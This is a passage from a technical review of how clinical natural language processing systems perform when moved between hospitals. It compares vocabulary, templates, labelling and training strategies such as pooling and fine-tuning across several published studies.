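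That conclusion is plausible but depends partly on judgement, because the number of unmatched Melbourne groups changed with the similarity the team required for a match. A hospital with twice as many cases will also tend to produce more small, specialised groups. The average similarity in meaning across all the self-harm notes, rather than group by group, was only 0.46.

The comparison also doesn't establish why the model's score fell. To test an explanation, researchers would have to remove one difference and measure the score again. For example, they could replace every string like "valiumx4" with a standard label for the drug and dose. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of standardisation but haven't tested it. They also report no score for a model trained on both hospitals' notes, so the study is evidence of what differs between the hospitals, but not of whether multi-site training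 would help. The 2022 model worked from word counts, and a language model that has already learned that "od" and "overdose" mean the same thing might lose less accuracy between the two hospitals.

### One finding, two vocabularies

Brain scan reports from different hospitals can be very similar overall and still differ in a way that matters. Fu and colleagues were looking for silent brain infarction, damage from a blocked artery that shows on a scan even though the patient never had stroke symptoms. Using 500 reports from each hospital, they calculated a similarity of 0.82, almost the same as for single words in Melbourne and Latrobe.

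"No acute territorial infarct" was a stock phrase in the Tufts reports but never appeared in the Mayo reports. For damage to the brain's white matter, a Mayo radiologist might write "mild leukoaraiosis". A Tufts radiologist would describe scattered, non-specific dark spots in the white matter that probably reflected chronic small vessel disease. Rules written at Mayo around the word "leukoaraiosis" would miss the Tufts description, even if the reports were otherwise similar. Tufts radiologists used templates, while Mayo radiologists wrote more freely. Reports averaged 368 words and symbols at Tufts and 217 at Mayo.

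Differences like this are common even for ordinary symptoms. Ferraro, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*, compared how emergency departments in Utah and Pittsburgh described 70 findings relevant to influenza. The wording differed significantly for 49 of them. To record laboured breathing, for example, one doctor wrote that a child "was using his accessory muscles for respiration", while another described the skin drawing in below and above the breastbone.

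### Section headings and templates

Ferraro and colleagues also measured how such differences affect a system. Teams at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center each wrote rules to extract the 70 findings. Each team had 200 local notes, used the same software framework and worked without contact with the other. The researchers then ran both sets of rules on new notes from both places.

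| Rules written in | Notes from | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Utah | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Pittsburgh | Utah | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Utah | Pittsburgh | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Unlike the transfers to Michigan, Florida and Latrobe, this design includes a comparable system built at the target site. Pittsburgh's rules lost three points of F1 when applied to Utah's notes, but Utah's own rules did no better there, so the Utah notes may have been harder. Utah's rules lost nine points when applied to Pittsburgh's notes and scored twelve points below Pittsburgh's own rules.

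Most of that gap seems to come from section headings. Utah's programmer had written rules to identify sections by recognising about 150 variants of the headings in local notes. Pittsburgh's notes had 15 types of heading, and the Utah system recognised none of them. It therefore skipped large parts of the notes, and recall fell to 0.53 while precision held up. Utah's rules also tended to require particular words around a finding, whereas Pittsburgh's often matched the bare term anywhere in the note. The extra detail in Utah's rules improved results on Utah's own notes very little.

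In the larger system, a statistical classifier used these findings to estimate the probability that a patient had influenza. Ye, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems*, tested each site's whole system at both sites. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a system ranks a random influenza patient above a random patient without influenza. Pittsburgh's system scored 0.95 in Pittsburgh and 0.94 in Utah. Utah's system scored 0.93 in Utah and 0.87 in Pittsburgh.

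Ye and colleagues tried to reverse the second loss by retraining the classifier on 41,189 visits to Pittsburgh's emergency departments, while still using Utah's rules to read the notes. The score fell slightly further, to 0.84. Local training data couldn't make up for text that Utah's rules had already discarded. When the researchers instead kept Utah's classifier and gave it findings from Pittsburgh's rules, the score rose to 0.91.

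Templates cause a different problem because they change what a sentence means. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* (Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues, 2022) examined how three institutions recorded whether older patients could dress, bathe and walk unaided. One institution's notes contained a questionnaire with entries such as "Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No". A program that handles each sentence separately finds "difficulty dressing" without the "No" that follows, and may record a disability that the patient has denied. Another institution used a physiotherapy template with entries like "Transfer Goal: Maximal assistance", which describes a target rather than what the patient can do now. The third institution used almost no templates for this information.

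The patients at all three institutions belonged to the same study of ageing, so differences in who was ill are less likely than usual to explain differences in the notes. The amount of text still varied greatly. The sampled records had fewer than five mentions of daily activities per patient at the first institution, about 18 at the second and fewer than two at the third.

Some of these formats depended on the record software. The first institution's older system, GE Centricity, produced a sentence listing the tasks a patient could manage, and the questionnaire appeared in notes from its replacement, Epic. All three institutions had moved to Epic by 2018, but hospitals can customise its templates, so using the same software doesn't guarantee the same text. Because the software changed, one hospital's notes from before and after 2018 can differ in layout as much as notes from two hospitals.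 A team with access to only one site could use the older notes for some of that variety, though it would learn nothing about other hospitals' patients or staff.

### Which notes exist, and who writes them

In the influenza study, emergency visits had an average of two notes each in Pittsburgh and 1.2 in Utah. Utah's rules missed nearly half of the findings in Pittsburgh's notes but still extracted 22 findings per visit from them, compared with only 16 from Utah's own notes. A classifier that relied on the number of findings could treat this as a difference in how ill the patients were.

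Something similar may have happened in eMERGE, a network of American hospitals that develops shared methods for finding patients with particular conditions. In *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) describe adding language processing to the network's methods for six conditions. The method for patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease did worse at the second site, and they suspect this was because of how its model used counts of features. They also found it hard to select the same kinds of notes everywhere, because hospitals categorise notes differently. A system can therefore fail at a new hospital because it is given the wrong notes.

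What a note contains depends on who wrote it as well as on its category. Seven clinicians at one institution told Fu and colleagues that physiotherapists and occupational therapists wrote most of the text about patients' daily activities, such as dressing and bathing. Nurses recorded the same information in flowsheets, which are stored separately from the notes, and doctors added only brief comments. A researcher who extracted only the doctors' notes would find little about these activities, even though the hospital had recorded them in detail.

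Chen and colleagues suggest that staffing might explain some of the differences between the Australian hospitals. Royal Melbourne has a mental health team in its emergency department and Latrobe does not, which could be why stressful events and psychiatric diagnoses were more predictive in Melbourne. But triage staff write their notes when a patient arrives, probably before a specialist has assessed the patient. Any influence the team has on the wording may therefore be indirect, perhaps by making other staff more likely to ask about a patient's circumstances.

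Hospitals also differ in how quickly notes reach the record system. By the end of the day a patient arrived, 60% of Pittsburgh's visits had at least one note available, compared with 38% of Utah's. A day later, the figures were 81% and 94%. The delay lowered the score of Utah's system on Utah's own notes, which was 0.74 on the day of arrival and 0.92 the next day. Such delays matter to a health department trying to detect an outbreak, but researchers working from a finished archive would not see them.

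### Patients, tests and reporting habits

Some differences between hospitals lie, or appear to lie, in their patients. Among people over 50 who had a CT scan, Fu and colleagues found silent infarctions in 12.5% of reports at Mayo and 7.4% at Tufts. Mayo may attract more patients from far away, who may have more complicated illnesses. But interviews with the people who labelled the reports pointed to another explanation. Some radiologists at Tufts had traditionally considered these small infarcts unimportant and didn't always report them.

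The two explanations have different consequences for a system. If Tufts has fewer patients with infarcts, only the label frequency has changed, and a report that mentions no infarct means the same thing at both hospitals. If Tufts radiologists leave infarcts out of their reports, a report that mentions none is weaker evidence that the brain is undamaged. We can't tell which is true from the text alone. Radiologists did reread 162 scans for the study, half from each hospital, but the published agreement between scans and reports is an average over the two hospitals.

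Which hospital reported white matter disease more often depended on the type of scan, so comparing only one type would be misleading. On CT scans of people over 50, the disease appeared in 28.7% of Mayo's reports and 55.0% of Tufts's. On MRI scans, it appeared in 69.2% of Mayo's reports and 51.7% of Tufts's.

Local testing habits can affect the labels. Ye and colleagues counted a patient as having influenza only if a laboratory test was positive. Doctors ordered these tests in 3.5% of emergency visits in Utah and 0.8% in Pittsburgh, so Pittsburgh's non-influenza group probably included more untested patients who had influenza. When the team also accepted doctors' diagnosis codes in Utah, the number of influenza cases rose from 661 to 1,090, but the systems' scores changed by only about 0.01. The labeling problem was likely worse in Pittsburgh, where the team didn't have the codes to repeat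 the check.

### What more hospitals could teach a model

A model trained on labelled reports from both Mayo and Tufts can learn that "leukoaraiosis" and a description of scattered white matter spots should get the same label. In the self-harm study, adding Latrobe's notes to Melbourne's could let a model learn 152 single words that were predictive only at Latrobe.

It is less certain how much of that would help at a third hospital. "Section 351" belongs to the law of one Australian state, so the phrase would be useless in Sydney, which is in another state. It means that police brought the patient in because of concern about their mental health, but a model that only counts words can't recognize that meaning in a different phrase. Training on notes from more hospitals should therefore help most when their vocabularies overlap with the new hospital's, or when the model can connect different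 phrases with similar meanings.

Using notes from more sites might also make a system less likely to rely on headings and layout. If Utah's programmer had seen a few Pittsburgh notes, he or she would surely have noticed that the heading rules didn't work on them. A design that ignores local quirks also protects against them. Pittsburgh's team wrote rules that worked in Utah without seeing any Utah notes, mainly by keeping the rules simple.

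Other differences require local information. In a study of childhood asthma, researchers compared records for 298 children at Mayo with records for 298 at Sanford Children's Hospital. The similarity was 0.669 for words but 0.944 for topics and 0.971 for concepts related to asthma, much the same pattern as in the self-harm notes. The kinds of note that mentioned asthma also differed. A program built at Mayo to identify children with asthma had an F1 of 0.937 there and 0.813 at Sanford. Adjusting the program to Sanford's records raised its F1 there to 0.908, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

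Adjusting a program to a set of records can make its score on those same records misleadingly high. *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* (2018) describes a fairer test, in which researchers adapted the program on half of the Sanford children and tested it on the other half. The program found 92% of the children with asthma, and 89% of the children it identified had the condition, giving an F1 of about 0.90. The improvement therefore held for children whose records were not used to adapt the program. However, it came from studying the target hospital, so it doesn't show that training on several other hospitals would have achieved the same.

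Applying local knowledge need not take long. The eMERGE teams typically spent six months or more developing and checking a method, after which other hospitals could install it in weeks. Pacheco and colleagues advise developers to plan for local changes from the start, for instance by letting each hospital specify which of its notes to use. Someone at the hospital still has to know which notes those are, and a larger training set from elsewhere won't contain that information.

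Missing information is harder to fix. In *Feasibility Assessment of Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Medical Records*, Gong, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) searched Chinese hospital records for social determinants of health, the living conditions and habits that affect a patient's health, such as education, insurance and smoking. They found information they could extract in 99.9% of the records at one hospital but only 82.8% at another. They attribute the variation to how much detail doctors recorded and to each hospital's standards for writing records. A model trained at the first hospital might learn that a record with no mention of smoking belongs to a non-smoker, but at the second hospital the doctor may not have asked.

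## Does adding a second hospital's notes to the training data help?

Adding a hospital's notes to the training data usually raises a system's scores at that hospital. It is harder to show that the added notes help at a third hospital, or that outside notes add much to what a hospital could achieve by training on its own. Few teams have trained the same system with and without the extra notes, and some of those teams also changed the test notes or the amount of training data.

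### A competition with notes from Boston and Seattle

In *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (2023), Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner describe a competition in which 15 teams worked on the same two sites' notes, building systems to find five social determinants of health: alcohol use, drug use, tobacco use, employment, and living situation. In the title, n2c2 stands for National NLP Clinical Challenges, a series of such competitions, and UW for the University of Washington in Seattle.

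The organisers used the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), which has 1,877 labelled passages from MIMIC-III and 2,528 from UW. Each passage is the social history section of a longer note. A system first has to find the trigger, the word that introduces a topic, such as "cocaine". It then fills in details, called arguments. Some arguments are categories, such as whether drug use is current, past or denied, and others are phrases from the note, such as "2 packs" or "for the past 8 years".

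Teams first trained on MIMIC notes and ran their systems on other MIMIC notes. Next they ran systems trained on the same MIMIC notes on notes from UW. The organisers then released labelled UW notes, and the teams trained on both sites' notes before a final test at UW. Five teams have published F1 scores for all three tests:

| Team | Trained on MIMIC, tested on MIMIC | Trained on MIMIC, tested at UW | Trained on both, tested at UW |
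|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.889 |
| Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | 0.879 | 0.766 | 0.881 |
| University of Florida | 0.893 | 0.736 | 0.785 |
| University of Texas at San Antonio | 0.837 | 0.699 | 0.860 |
| Philips Research | 0.852 | 0.695 | 0.829 |

Every team scored higher at UW in the final test, by between 0.05 and 0.16. Florida's gain was small, and its system had a precision of 0.923 but a recall of only 0.683. The teams had just two days between receiving the labelled UW notes and submitting their answers, which may not have been enough time for Florida's system because it has many separately trained parts.

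Microsoft scored highest in all three tests, but its lead over the runner-up was never statistically significant. The company also used an in-house labelled dataset, so its system wasn't a pure case of single-site training, although the dataset appeared to make little difference in Microsoft's own tests.

### How much of the loss came from harder notes

The middle column of the table makes the move to UW look worse than it was. For that test, the organisers used 2,010 UW notes that later became training data, and they had picked most of them to be difficult. They had chosen 79% of the 1,751 notes in UW's training set by active learning, in which a program selects notes that a preliminary model is unsure about and that differ from one another. *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020), the original paper on the corpus, reports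 that notes chosen this way mentioned past or current drug use two and a half times as often as randomly chosen ones.

*Task formulation for Extracting Social Determinants of Health from Clinical Narratives* (Torii, Finn and colleagues, 2023) describes Kaiser Permanente's entry, whose F1 fell from 0.884 on MIMIC to 0.768 at UW. The paper's counts imply that the UW notes also had more to extract, about 12 items per note compared with about 9 in MIMIC. The leading systems did worse on notes that described several events of the same type, such as past heroin use and current cannabis use, so some of the fall would have occurred even if the two sites had written in the same style.

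Lybarger and colleagues also give results for the 259 randomly chosen UW notes in that test. On those notes, the average F1 of the three leading teams was 0.04 lower than on MIMIC for triggers and 0.07 lower for each kind of argument. Although the three teams weren't quite the same in both tests, these differences are a much fairer estimate of the loss than the 0.13 gap between Microsoft's first two scores.

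The gain from adding UW notes needs the same correction. The final test used 518 randomly chosen UW notes, so Microsoft's score rose from 0.774 to 0.889 partly because the notes were easier. Scores in the final test were close to those on MIMIC, which suggests that the UW training notes recovered most of a loss of 0.04 to 0.07 and probably didn't add the full 0.115.

The loss was also uneven. For living situation, F1 on the random notes fell by 0.14 for triggers and by 0.17 for the categories. An overall score doesn't show this unevenness, partly because it counts triggers and arguments separately, and triggers are often easy to find. Torii and colleagues point out that a system can find most of them by memorising a few common words, such as "ETOH" for alcohol. One of their weaker systems found 273 of the 308 alcohol triggers in the MIMIC test notes but correctly identified only 53 of the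 151 denials of drinking.

### What the MIMIC-trained systems got wrong in Seattle

The organisers read the notes that the leading systems had handled badly. Some UW notes contained blank forms, such as "Tobacco use: _ Alcohol: _ Drug Use: _", and the systems reported substance use from them. The systems also missed substance use under the heading "toxic habits", and tobacco when it appeared as "nicotine" in a UW note.

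MIMIC's notes usually described homelessness with the word "homeless". Staff at UW also wrote "undomiciled" or "living on street", or named a local shelter, such as Union Gospel Mission. The systems often missed these descriptions or put them in the wrong category. They also incorrectly treated "Lives in a private residence" as a complete description of a living situation. It doesn't count under the annotation guideline because it doesn't specify whether the patient lives alone, with family or with others.

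The systems made different errors on employment. They sometimes attributed a relative's job to the patient, and they had difficulty with sentences that lacked a familiar cue such as "works", as in "Cleans carpets for a living".

Labelled UW notes could help with all of these, but some of what a model learns from them is more useful at other hospitals than the rest. A model that has learned to ignore UW's blank forms might also ignore another hospital's, and "undomiciled" means the same thing everywhere. Shelter names, however, have to be learned more or less one at a time. Lybarger and colleagues list a UW note that mentions "Compass housing", another regional shelter, among the cases that were difficult even for the systems trained on both sites.

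### What did the MIMIC notes contribute?

Microsoft's model might have scored 0.889 without the MIMIC notes. By the final test, the teams had 2,010 labelled notes from UW and 1,504 from MIMIC, but the competition included no model trained on the UW notes alone.

The original corpus paper doesn't report a system trained on UW notes alone either. Lybarger and colleagues trained their extraction system on MIMIC notes alone, to test active learning, and on the two sites' notes together. The pooled system still did worse on UW notes for some kinds of information, even though UW had supplied 1,820 of the 3,136 training notes. Its F1 for the type of living situation was 0.93 on MIMIC notes and 0.81 on UW notes, and for the status of drug use it was 0.90 and 0.82. Tobacco scores were equal, and alcohol scores were slightly higher on UW notes.

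Differences between the sites' patients and documents explain some of this. UW's passages came from four types of note, including emergency and progress notes, while MIMIC's all came from discharge summaries. In the test notes, 26% of the living situations at UW were homelessness, compared with 2% in MIMIC. Denials, which are the easiest drug mentions to classify, made up 57% of drug mentions at UW and 80% in MIMIC. The competition's systems also lost the most performance on living situation when they moved to UW, so some of that loss probably came from harder cases. Because the label rates differ so much, a model trained on both sites' notes could also learn to treat signs that a note came from UW as evidence of homelessness. Researchers have since used SHAC to study this problem.

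Sushil, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-institution text mining to uncover clinical associations*, ran the comparison that the competition lacked, but with MIMIC as the target. They trained models from scratch on between 100 and 500 MIMIC notes. They also trained a model on all the labelled UW notes and then fine-tuned it on the same MIMIC notes. The models trained first on UW notes did better on 1,174 other MIMIC notes. But all the F1 scores were between 0.57 and 0.65, so the UW notes added at most 0.08.

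Sushil and colleagues think the models did better because they learned from more notes. If so, the same number of extra MIMIC notes might have helped as much or more, but the team didn't test this. For a hospital with only 100 labelled notes of its own, the reason for the improvement hardly matters, because the UW notes are already labelled and labelling more of its own would take many hours.

The size of the benefit may depend on the model. Sushil and colleagues used a small neural network that started with no information about what words meant, while the competition's leading teams used language models already trained on large amounts of text. A model that already links "nicotine" with tobacco has less to gain from another hospital's examples of the word.

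The team also trained its network on UW notes alone and got an average F1 of 0.68 on held-out UW notes. Its competition entry, trained on notes from both sites, scored 0.681 at UW. The two scores aren't directly comparable, so their closeness isn't good evidence that the MIMIC notes added nothing. The entry may have used a different version of the model, and the tests of the UW-only model included the deliberately difficult notes, which would tend to lower its score.

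Better extraction also made little difference when Sushil and colleagues studied whether patients' social circumstances were associated with an order not to resuscitate or intubate them. For employment, drug use and tobacco use, the associations based on the software's output differed considerably from those based on human labels. The choice between the UW model, the fine-tuned models and the local models made no meaningful difference. Only 99 of the 1,174 admissions involved such an order, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. The three kinds of model also gave similar associations across 37,668 admissions, but these had no human labels, so nobody could check which model came closest to the truth.

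### How much room is there for improvement?

Unlike most studies of transfer, *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) includes a model trained on the target hospital's own notes. The final classifier in the study's multi-stage system was trained on notes from Royal Melbourne Hospital. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.887 on other notes from Royal Melbourne, 0.884 at Latrobe and 0.816 at a third Australian hospital.

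The system probably scored lower at the third hospital because that hospital's notes were harder for it to classify, wherever its training notes came from. When the researchers trained the final classifier on the third hospital's own notes, almost all of the gap remained. It scored only 0.824, and its F1 was 0.787, compared with 0.772 for the version trained in Melbourne. The earlier stages of the system stayed the same, though, so a system built entirely from local notes might have done better.

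*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) also found that pooling data improved little on local training. The study used coded events from patients' records instead of notes, but it made a comparison that is missing from the competition. The researchers trained models separately at three institutions, including MIMIC's Boston hospital, and then trained one on all three institutions' data. Pooling raised the average area under the receiver operating characteristic curve from 0.810 to 0.816, with gains of 0.003 to 0.009 at the individual institutions. The average area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.341 to 0.354.

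Coded records don't contain anything like "toxic habits", so pooling might help more with notes. Each institution in that study also had a large dataset of its own, while most hospitals that want to extract something from notes have only a few hundred labelled examples. Outside data should help those hospitals more, as it did in Sushil and colleagues' experiment.

The benefit for rare categories can also be larger than the average benefit. *Deep Transfer Learning Across Cancer Registries for Information Extraction from Pathology Reports* (2019) examines whether cancer registries, which collect reports from many hospitals, can improve their systems by sharing what a neural network has learned. The improvement appeared in the categories with few cases. Homelessness is similarly rare in MIMIC. The MIMIC test notes in the corpus paper describe 244 living situations, and only about five of them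 are homelessness. A Boston hospital could label hundreds more of its own notes and still have few examples of homelessness, while UW's notes have plenty.

### COVID-19 symptoms at three hospitals

The competition provided thousands of labelled notes. In *An open natural language processing (NLP) framework for EHR-based clinical research*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2023) had only 369 for their study of 20 signs and symptoms of COVID-19: 313 from the Mayo Clinic, 36 from the University of Minnesota and 20 from the University of Kentucky. The hospitals belonged to the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), an American research network.

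The team first built two systems from Mayo notes alone. One used rules, and the other was a version of BERT, a language model, that had already learned from medical text. To make the rules multi-site, the team ran them on training notes from the other two hospitals, looked at the errors and added rules for eight of the symptoms. It retrained BERT on the three hospitals' training notes together. These are the F1 scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

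| System | Tested at | Developed at Mayo only | Developed with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Mayo | 0.876 (0.852–0.897) | 0.884 (0.859–0.905) |
| Rules | Kentucky | 0.697 (0.631–0.751) | 0.769 (0.687–0.834) |
| Rules | Minnesota | 0.754 (0.717–0.795) | 0.806 (0.761–0.849) |
| BERT | Mayo | 0.655 (0.578–0.695) | 0.655 (0.574–0.695) |
| BERT | Kentucky | 0.442 (0.367–0.506) | 0.492 (0.402–0.579) |
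| BERT | Minnesota | 0.567 (0.519–0.614) | 0.637 (0.578–0.695) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that notes from several hospitals made both systems generalise better. The results for the rules are weak evidence of this because, according to a footnote, the team tested the revised rules at Kentucky and Minnesota on the training and test notes combined. The test therefore included notes on which earlier errors had prompted the new rules, and a system ought to do better on those.

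The rules improved mostly in recall, which rose from 0.755 to 0.859 at Kentucky and from 0.833 to 0.918 at Minnesota, as one would expect if somebody had read the notes and added the phrases that the old rules missed. The Kentucky notes contain 137 labelled mentions of symptoms. If both scores cover all of them, the revised rules found only about 14 more, and a few notes with unusual wording could account for that.

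The confidence intervals overlap in every row, but the improvement could still be real, especially if the team tested both versions on the same notes. In that case, the difference between the versions can be more certain than either score. But with 20 notes from one hospital and 36 from the other, even a real improvement could be much larger or smaller than the one in the table.

BERT's scores have no such footnote, and they rose by 0.05 at Kentucky and 0.07 at Minnesota. But some of the published figures look wrong. At Mayo, precision, recall and F1 are identical to three decimal places before and after retraining, under two different methods of averaging. A neural network retrained on different notes would almost never produce such a match. Minnesota's confidence interval after retraining is also identical to Mayo's before it. Somebody may have copied figures into the wrong rows.

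The labels on the outside hospitals' notes were also less reliable. Two annotators from Mayo labelled all the notes after practising only on Mayo's. Before they discussed their disagreements, the F1 score for agreement between them was 0.686 on Mayo's notes, 0.521 on Minnesota's and 0.373 on Kentucky's. For shortness of breath, it was 0.700 at Mayo and 0.242 at Kentucky. The discussions should have improved the final labels, but some of the apparent errors at Kentucky may still be the annotators' mistakes. Liu and colleagues recommend that each hospital label its own notes, because local staff know how and why their colleagues write them.

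Both outside hospitals contributed to the revised systems, so even with better labels this would not have been a test of a new hospital. The team could have revised the rules using only Kentucky's notes and tested them on Minnesota's, then done the reverse. With so few notes the result would have been imprecise, but it would have shown whether rules learned from one outside hospital helped at another.

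### Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data

In *Do neural information extraction algorithms generalize across institutions?*, Santus, Li and colleagues (2019) ran a test of that kind with far more data. They collected 24,881 breast pathology reports from seven hospitals and labelled nine attributes describing cancer and atypia (abnormal cells). They trained the same type of neural network on reports from one, two or four hospitals, then tested each version at five institutions, including some that had supplied no training reports.

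Accuracy across institutions was 93.87% when the network was trained on reports from one hospital, 95.7% with two and 96% with four. At hospitals that supplied no training reports, the four-hospital network was 2.13 percentage points more accurate than the one-hospital network and 0.3 points more accurate than the two-hospital network. These margins equal the differences between the overall figures, so the overall figures probably apply to the unseen hospitals too.

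Because accuracy was already about 94%, the two-point gain from adding a second hospital's notes eliminated about 30% of the errors. The one-hospital network got about 6.1 answers in 100 wrong, and the two-hospital network got about 4.3 wrong. The four-hospital network got about 4.0 wrong, so the next two hospitals together eliminated only about 7% of the remaining errors.

Adding hospitals to the training data did not improve accuracy at hospitals whose reports were already in it. This resembles the small gains from pooling coded records. A hospital that has plenty of labelled reports and wants a system only for itself would have gained little from joining the project, but one with no labelled reports would have been better off with the network trained on several hospitals' reports.

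With so many reports, the choice of hospitals is a bigger concern than chance. If the first hospital wrote unusual reports, almost any second hospital would have helped. If the second hospital's reports closely resembled those at the unseen hospitals, training on that hospital alone might have done as well as training on both. Pathology reports are also more standardised than clinical notes, so the figures may not apply to a task such as finding homelessness in a social history.

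Adding the second hospital's reports may have made the training data larger as well as more varied. Santus and colleagues drew learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training reports, so readers can compare the one-hospital and two-hospital networks at the same number of reports.

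## How should data from several hospitals be combined?

Santus and colleagues used the simplest method, pooled training, in which a team combines the sites' notes and trains a model once on all of them. In sequential training, a team trains a model on one site's notes and then continues with the next site's. If the last notes come from the target site, that last step is called fine-tuning.

The methods differ in how much influence each site has. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error on the training notes. In pooled training, that total covers every site, so the site with the most notes has the most influence. If hospital A supplies 1,000 notes and hospital B supplies 250, A's notes make up 80% of the data, and the model may suit A at B's expense. Drawing equally from both hospitals during training prevents this. In sequential training, errors on A's notes stop counting once training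 moves on to B. The model may then lose some of what it learned from A, so the order of the sites can matter.

Sequential training is also easier to arrange, because nobody needs all the notes in one place. In *Classification of kinetic-related injury in hospital triage data using NLP* (2025), researchers trained a model on public MIMIC notes and then on local triage notes. The local notes couldn't leave the hospital, and hospitals often lack the graphics processors that training may require, but the public notes could go to a cloud computing service.

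### Three corpora from one health system

*Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems* (Lee, Dobbins and colleagues, 2021) compared these strategies on de-identification using NeuroNER, an open-source neural network. Three of the corpora came from research competitions: discharge summaries from 2006, notes on patients with diabetes from 2014, and psychiatric notes from 2016.

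The team treated each corpus in turn as the target. NeuroNER's F1 was between 92.5 and 96.9 when they trained it on the target's own training notes, and between 58.2 and 82.3 when they trained it on only one of the other two corpora. When they pooled the other two, F1 was 79.5, 78.6 and 81.7 on the three targets.

Pooling beat the better single source on two of the three targets. On the third, the better source alone scored 82.3, higher than any pooled score. Single-source scores varied by 24 points and pooled scores by only three, so the main benefit of pooling was protection against a bad choice of source. This matters for a hospital with no labelled notes, because it cannot test which source suits it. But even the pooled models scored at least ten points below models trained on the target corpus.

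Some of that protection was against a problem that real notes wouldn't cause. The 2006 corpus, the weakest source, is hard to learn from because its organisers had replaced patients' names with strings such as "FREIERMFETHBREUN, HILDERINEMI", according to *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (Hartman, Howell and colleagues, 2020). A network can learn very little from them about what names look like. When Hartman and colleagues trained their network on that corpus, it found between 54% and 86% of the names in five other datasets. When they trained it on the 2014 corpus or on MIMIC discharge summaries, it found at least 92% in every dataset except the 2006 one.

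When Lee, Dobbins and colleagues trained on the two outside corpora one after the other, the order affected the score. The better order always ended with the corpus that had done better alone, which would make sense if the last notes have the most influence. A hospital with no labelled notes can't know which source to put last.

All three corpora came from one Boston health system, so these experiments test a change of note type and period more than a change of institution. Labeling rules can also differ between corpora. According to Hartman and colleagues, the 2014 guideline marks every year as an identifier, while the American privacy standard behind the 2006 guideline does not. Unless a team reconciles these rules before training, a network trained under one guideline scores lower under the other, even if it interprets the notes correctly.

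### Separating what the sites share

Lee, Dobbins and colleagues also tested two methods of domain generalisation, which aims to make a model trained on several sources work on one it has never seen. One of them splits some of the network's parameters *w* into a common part and a part specific to each source *i*:

*w*ᵢ = *w*(common) + *w*(specific to *i*)

During training, every source shapes the common part, while each source's specific part can learn patterns particular to that source, such as a heading that always comes before a doctor's name. A new hospital has no specific part, so the system uses only the common part there.

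The other method trains the network to predict both which words are identifiers and which corpus a note came from. Learning to recognise the features particular to each corpus is meant to help the network separate them from the general signs of a name or a date.

Neither method helped reliably, and fine-tuning remained the best strategy with or without them. Two sources may be too few, because a pattern that both happen to share looks like a general rule unless a third source lacks it.

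*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes almost the opposite approach, training a model so that its internal representation of a patient doesn't reveal the hospital. At a hospital left out of training, this raised the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve by 2.3 points and reduced calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual rates, by 29% compared with ordinary training. A simple classifier had much more difficulty identifying the hospital from the representation, so the method removed information that identifies the hospital. But the test used a single unseen hospital and involved predicting outcomes, so it's unclear how much the method would help with marking phrases in notes.

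### From Boston to Seattle, and back

For a true change of institution, Lee, Dobbins and colleagues used a fourth corpus, from the University of Washington in Seattle. They compared all the options that a hospital with some labelled notes would have, in both directions:

| Training notes | F1 in Seattle | F1 in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| The other city's only | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| Local only | 91.1 | 88.6 |
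| Both, pooled | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| The other city's, then fine-tuning on local notes | 91.7 | 89.3 |

Two of these figures are uncertain because the paper also gives 78.1 for the first Seattle score and 89.0 for local training in Boston. If the 89.0 figure is right, pooling did not improve the score in either city. The Boston scores also can't be compared with those from the earlier experiments, where scores after training on the target corpus were never below 92.5.

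The local-only row provides a comparison that the competition on social determinants of health lacked. Training on only the other city's notes lowered F1 by 13 to 15 points. Training on local notes alone recovered those points, and adding the other city's notes raised F1 by at most 0.7 points more. Differences that small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

The change of hospital may not explain the whole loss. The public Boston corpora contain substitute identifiers, which their organisers inserted to protect patients, whereas the Seattle notes contain real ones. Real names may be more varied than invented ones, or appear in forms that the invented ones lack. When a network trained on the Boston notes is tested on the Seattle notes, both the hospital and the type of identifier change, and the scores don't separate the two effects. Training on local notes would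 help with both.

### From Boston to Florida

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, made the same comparison between the 2014 Boston corpus and notes from University of Florida Health. They first reconciled the two sets of labels. They had 997 training notes from Boston and 233 from Florida, and tested on 200 other Florida notes with 3,200 identifiers. Their F1 scores count only exact matches, but the last column is calculated from recall figures that also accept partial matches.

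| Training notes | F1 in Florida | Identifiers missed or mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.874 | 267 |
| Florida only | 0.920 | 231 |
| Both, pooled | 0.926 | 165 |
| Boston, then fine-tuning on Florida notes | 0.929 | 192 |

Fine-tuning had the highest F1, as it did in Seattle, but the pooled model missed the fewest identifiers. That might be a good reason to prefer pooling for de-identification, where recall matters more than precision. Boston's notes made up 81% of the pooled data, but the model evidently still learned from Florida's. Fine-tuning was faster than training from scratch because it took half as many passes through the training data.

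The Boston-only model had some information from the Florida hospitals, because all four models had access to lists of names that included people and staff there. With neither those lists nor added information about grammar and word shape, the Boston-only model's F1 was 0.857.

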